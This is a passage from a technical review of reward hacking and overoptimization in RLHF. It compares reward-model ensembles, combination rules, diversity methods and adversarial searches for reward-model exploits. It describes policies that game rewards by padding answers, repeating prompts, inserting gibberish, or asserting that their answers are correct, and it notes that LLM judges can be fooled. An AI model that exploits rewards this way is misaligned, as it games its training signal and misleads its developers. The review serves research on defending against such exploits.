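| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

The exploits were often crude. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. On Llama-Nemotron, people confirmed far more of the attacks than the Llama judge did, partly because the judge had to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders to count an attack. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such judges can be fooled too, which is a risk for any system that sends flagged outputs to another language model.

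To repair a reward model, they pair each successful attack with a better-than-average ordinary response and label the attack as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preferences and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more attack pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so that benchmark would not have revealed the improvement.

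No one checks the added labels. That is reasonable when nearly every attack is a real exploit, but it could go wrong with ambiguous outputs. If the target scores accuracy and the second model scores length, a short correct answer might pass the filter, and training on the automatic label would push the new reward model to prefer longer answers. The risk is greater with a disagreement-trained ensemble, where some members may have learned a bad reward by design. A developer should have people check at least a sample of the pairs before training on them.

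Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement barely predicted which were better, but −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses. The second correlation is partly a result of the design, because the attacks all have fairly high target scores. Most of the variation in disagreement therefore comes from the second model, and the correlation mainly shows that its low scores were justified. Still, the contrast supports acting only on unusually high disagreement rather than penalizing every small difference. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses any exploit that both reward models score highly.

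### A pilot that selects prompts by disagreement

Afrin and Shihab tested whether reward model disagreement can be used to choose better prompts for DPO. They started two policies from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained each for three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated several responses per prompt, and the reward models scored them on a common scale. One policy trained on the prompts with the highest average disagreement, and the other on an equal number of random prompts.

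They repeated the experiment with three training seeds and scored the policies with a separate reward model on 120 prompts. Disagreement selection was ahead by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points. The average lead was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot neither shows a benefit nor rules one out.

Three seeds were too few for a clear result from the exact test that Afrin and Shihab used. The test considers every way of reversing the signs of the three differences, which gives eight combinations. All three differences were positive, the most favourable pattern possible, but the two-sided p-value was still 2/8, or 0.25. The test needs at least six seeds to give a p-value below 0.05.

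The source of the labels also limits what the pilot can show. In both arms, the average of the reward models' scores decided which response was better. When the models disagreed about a prompt, no person or outside judge decided which was right. If most of them rewarded length, DPO would probably train the policy to write longer answers. The pilot therefore tests whether contested prompts make better training material, but not whether human labels for those prompts would improve the reward.

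Prompt offsets may also have affected the selection, because putting the reward models on a common scale doesn't remove them. The members may have agreed on how to rank the responses to some of the selected prompts. Selecting by reversed preferences would avoid this. Afrin and Shihab also planned comparisons with prompts matched for length and initial reward, which would show whether any gain came from longer or harder prompts, but they ran only the comparison with random selection.

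## Whether diversity reduces overoptimization

The DPO pilot used the average of several reward models' scores to decide which responses were better. Developers can combine the scores in other ways, and the choice matters more when a policy is optimized for high scores. Diversity can help because averaging partly cancels the models' individual errors, or because a developer can subtract the models' disagreement from the reward. Neither method removes an error that every model shares.

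### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. Mean optimization rewards a response with the members' average score, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest score that any member gives. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. For k members with scores r₁ to r_k and mean r̄, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar{r}, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = \bar{r} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

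where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example below, the first four members reward length and the fifth tries to score accuracy. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Padded and wrong | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary and correct | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Very short and excellent | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
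| Wrong in a way that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks the padded answer above the ordinary one. Worst-case optimization reverses that order because it uses only the lowest score each response receives. Uncertainty weighting also reverses it, but only if λ is above about 0.42. All three rules rank the last response highest, and all three rank the excellent short answer below the ordinary one because four of the five members score it too low.

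The two conservative rules need scores on a common scale. If one member's offset for a prompt is ten points below the others', that member nearly always supplies the minimum, and the policy effectively trains against a single reward model.

### Five members that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues provide the baseline for a standard ensemble. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and to label pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main results. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

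They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimization and ended up to 30% above the average result for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to 75%, but the mean rule overoptimized, unlike the two conservative rules. A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than the percentages.

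Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, 20 times as strong, which held the policy back considerably. The ensemble therefore had a substantial practical benefit, since it let the policy move further from its starting point without harm.

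The variance among ensemble members during PPO helps explain the result. With noisy labels, variance rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean reward, but rose by only about 20% under uncertainty weighting, which penalizes variance. The mean-optimizing policy was therefore moving towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. Identical reward models would have had no variance to penalize, so even the small differences that come from a random seed were useful.

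Adding a fourth member to the ensemble brought a noticeable gain, but a fifth usually added little. If different seeds give the members only slightly different errors, further members mostly duplicate the existing ones.

The experiment favoured ensembles by using random label reversals, which add noise but don't train reward models to follow a consistent false rule, such as "prefer lists". Human annotators can have consistent biases, which would produce shared errors. The gold model may also have had biases, but its scores counted as the truth. If it scored long answers too highly, a proxy that did the same was not counted as wrong.

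*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ensemble members need to be separate networks. It compared three complete reward models with three heads on one shared network, using the lowest score in each ensemble as the reward. The proxy models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. After 15 epochs of PPO, the two ensembles reached similar gold rewards, and both avoided the decline that a single reward model produced.

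Separate networks therefore added little in this test. The complete models were not very diverse either, since all three began from the same fine-tuned language model. The result supports using more efficient ensembles in place of standard ones, but it leaves open whether more diverse members would do better.

### Members from different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the best available test of whether diversity itself helps. From the 25 reward models for each task, they formed ensembles of five whose members came either from one pretraining run or from five different ones. Both kinds of ensemble used the same 25 models, so differences in the members' quality probably don't explain the results.

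The first tests used best-of-n, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
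| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

These figures use the mean. Pretraining seeds did better than fine-tuning seeds in every row, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those choices, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of pretraining seeds for summaries, but the difference for dialogue was not statistically significant.

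Reinforcement learning pushes the policy much further. The next table shows the reward the larger model assigns to summarization policies trained against the mean score. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy optimize harder, so a drop in reward from the first row of a pair to the second is a sign of overoptimization.

| Reward model size | KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
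|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Diversity made the clearest difference at 770 million parameters, where weakening the penalty lowered the reward with the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble but raised it with the pretraining ensemble. At 220 million parameters, all three led to overoptimization, though the reward fell least with the pretraining ensemble. At 3 billion, the two ensembles performed about equally well.

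Diversity also mattered more than penalizing disagreement. In dialogue, with the smallest reward models and a KL penalty of 0.025, using the mean score of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds gave a reward of 0.04. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores raised this to 0.24, while using members with different pretraining seeds raised it to 1.22. Doing both gave only 0.64. In best-of-n, taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

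This seems to conflict with the finding by Coste and colleagues that the conservative rules were safer. Their best-of-n search used 12,500 candidates instead of 64, and the mean failed there only when the labels were noisy. Conservative rules may therefore be most useful when the members have large individual errors and the search covers enough candidates to find them.

Even in the pretraining ensembles, members shared serious errors. Besides writing the longer summaries and needless lists described earlier, the summarization policy copied more, and the longest passage its summaries shared with the source document doubled in length. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Varying the pretraining seed gave little advantage on that task. PaLM 2 also detected more reward hacking after reinforcement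 learning than the larger reward model did, possibly because that model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

### Spreading adapter weights apart

Pretraining a language model five times takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to create diversity during fine-tuning instead. Their method, UP-RLHF, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and learns a small correction to them. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, and each of the five ensemble members has its own pair.

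The method stacks the members' A matrices into one large matrix and adds a diversity term to the training objective:

$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values sᵢ. The denominator stops training from raising the term just by enlarging the weights. Suppose two members each have an A matrix with a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is about 1.41. Maximizing the ratio therefore pushes the members' rows to point in different directions.

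Ensemble members with different weights can still make the same predictions. A network may represent length in several directions, so two members could use perpendicular directions and both learn to reward length. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE avoid this problem because they compare predictions on unlabelled examples, which UP-RLHF doesn't use.

The preference loss also applies only to the ensemble's mean. If five members give the chosen response leads of 10, 6, 0, −2 and −4 points, the average lead is 2, and the loss is the same as if every member gave a lead of 2, even though two members score the rejected response higher. Individual members therefore need not fit the labels, and their disagreement need not reflect ambiguity in the data.

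| Base model | Full fine-tuning, one model | Ordinary LoRA ensemble | Diverse LoRA ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-330M | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences. The diversity term added one point on the larger model and nothing on the smaller one, so most of the gain came from the LoRA ensemble itself.

The diverse ensemble's effect on disagreement was more promising. With the ordinary ensemble, uncertainty rose quickly as the policy's KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made good responses hard to distinguish from the overoptimized ones between 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean still overoptimized significantly, and only an uncertainty penalty stopped it.

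None of these experiments isolates the effect of diversity on the final policy. The two LoRA ensembles are compared only on their uncertainty, and the final policies are compared only between the complete method and a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. The complete method differs from that baseline by using LoRA, an ensemble, the diversity term and the uncertainty penalty. Comparing it with a policy trained with the same penalty on an ordinary LoRA ensemble would show how much the diversity term contributes.

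### Evaluators from different model families

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used grade-school mathematics to test a group of evaluators from different developers, which might make more varied errors. They asked language models whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. With a single evaluator, the policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that it must be correct.

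They then used four evaluators: the policy itself (a Qwen model) and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their four log probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training. The policy had learned empty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Averaging logarithms already gives extra influence to an evaluator that assigns a low probability. If three evaluators give a wrong answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.16, whereas an answer that all four rate at 50% gets −0.69. The collapse therefore suggests that no evaluator kept assigning very low probabilities to wrong answers, though an explicit disagreement penalty might still have helped.

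Rentschler and Roberts got much better results by giving the evaluator a small amount of outside information. When it had the correct answer for 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it remained stable. An empty assertion no longer earned a high reward on the prompts where the evaluator had the answer.

These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and the experiment covered only one kind of task. It still shows that different model families can share an exploitable weakness. Afrin and Shihab's multi-family test can't settle whether mixing families helps reward models in best-of-n, because both of its two-member panels consisted of two DeBERTa models.

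### The cost of an ensemble

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the extra computing time with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. Training four models took about four hours instead of one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch took 4.04 times as long. The effect on a whole policy training run is smaller, because each step also includes generating responses and updating the policy's weights. If scoring takes 10% of each step, quadrupling the scoring time makes the step 30% longer.

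Memory can rule out an ensemble of complete reward models. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) could not run PPO with one because it would have required loading several models at once. In best-of-n, a LoRA ensemble matched the complete ensemble. Using separate heads or adapters on a shared base model avoids much of the memory use, but it also limits how different the members can be.

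A developer could instead use the same resources to train one larger reward model, and figures from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Five models of 220 million parameters each, or 1.1 billion in total, had a win rate of 72.1% for summaries, while a single model of 770 million had 79.2%. Five models of 770 million had a win rate of 85.0%, about the same as the 85.3% for one model of 3 billion. Under reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, however, the five 770-million models reached a reward of 2.04 and the 3-billion model reached 1.73. An ensemble may therefore be a better use of resources once its members are reasonably capable and the policy will optimize hard against them.

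Other methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble from one reward model. Fu and Xue copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train them together, then merge them by averaging their weights. Their merged model takes about two hours to train and scores responses as quickly as an ordinary one. GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policies:

| Version of the merged model | Ensemble rule | Merged model wins | Ties | Ensemble wins |
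|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four routed experts active | Mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| Four routed experts active | Worst case | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| Six routed experts active | Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Six routed experts active | Worst case | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean was the stronger of these two ensemble rules and beat one version of the merged model. Merging also removes the separate scores, so a developer can no longer flag outputs on which the reward models disagree.

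Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead calculate how easily a small change to the reward head would reverse a training update. An update reverses when the sign of the response's advantage flips, and the smallest change that can flip it is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar{h}\|}$$

where A is the advantage, h is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and h̄ is the average representation for the prompt. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change to guard against. With a distance of 10 and ε = 0.05, an advantage of 2 keeps 75% of its weight and an advantage of 0.5 keeps none.

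This resembles using every reward head close to the trained one, without training any of them. In most settings, it achieved a higher win rate than the other methods tested, including uncertainty-weighted ensembles. But it has a similar weakness, because a long wrong answer keeps its weight if all the nearby heads reward length.

Conservative rules also sacrifice some quality because they can penalize good answers. Members may disagree about an unusual answer because it is bad, or because the labelled data contain nothing like it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative with good responses close to the training data. If the policy stops producing good but unusual answers, nobody can label them and correct the reward, so the loss can persist.

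### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language reward ensemble with a DivDis, D-BAT or ACE loss and then optimized a policy against it. The nearest result is the *CoinRun* experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. An agent that maximized the average of two reward hypotheses did better than one with standard training, but not as well as one given the right hypothesis. The averaging agent could often satisfy both hypotheses by collecting the coin and then going right. Rewards for language can conflict more sharply, for example when one hypothesis favors long answers and the best answer is short.

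Suppose one head of an ensemble scores accuracy and the other scores length. A concise correct answer gets 3 for accuracy and −1 for length, while a very long wrong one gets −2 and 10. The wrong answer has the higher mean score, 4 to 1, but the correct one has the higher worst-case score, −1 to −2. Worst-case optimization prevents a high length score from making up for low accuracy, but it would still reward padding the correct answer until its length score reached 3. A few labels that identify the accuracy head could remove that incentive.

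Too much disagreement would destroy the reward. If two heads give every response exactly opposite scores, r and −r, then

$$R_{\text{mean}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = -|r|, \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = -\lambda r^2$$

The mean gives the policy nothing to learn from, and the other two rules give the highest reward when r is zero. If one head rewards length and another penalizes it, the policy would aim for average length and ignore accuracy. A disagreement loss that assumes too high a mix rate pushes heads toward opposing each other in this way.

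A direct test would compare these four rewards:

| Reward | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Standard ensemble | The protection that random seeds already provide |
| Ensemble from different pretraining runs | Whether disagreement training beats a form of diversity that already helps |
| Disagreement-trained ensemble | The effect of separating heads on unlabelled policy responses |
| One larger reward model with the same total cost | Whether any ensemble is worth its computing cost |

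The ensembles should have the same number of members and the same labelled pairs. Each should be tested with all three combination rules, and λ should be tuned separately for each ensemble. Disagreement training can raise the variance several times over, so a fixed λ would penalize that ensemble much more. If the experimenters use extra labels to choose a head, the other reward models should receive those labels too.

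The first version could use questions with checkable answers and preference data in which the correct answer is always longer. The experimenters would then know both possible rewards, accuracy and length, and could see whether any head had learned accuracy. A second version should use ordinary human preferences, where nobody knows the shortcuts in advance. In both versions, training should continue until the policy optimized against a single reward model has clearly declined. The evaluation should compare policies at equal KL divergence. An attack such as Adv-RM, from Bukharin and colleagues, could then search for exploits that ordinary training had missed.

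The evaluator must not share the ensemble's training data, or it may score the same errors highly. The test would also need about 2,200 prompts per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 87.3% and 90.0% in Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries, and each method would need several training runs.

The heads' scores would help explain any failure to reduce overoptimization. If true quality fell while disagreement stayed low, the heads would still share the error that the policy was exploiting. If disagreement was high on good and bad responses alike, the heads would probably be disagreeing about something irrelevant, such as punctuation.
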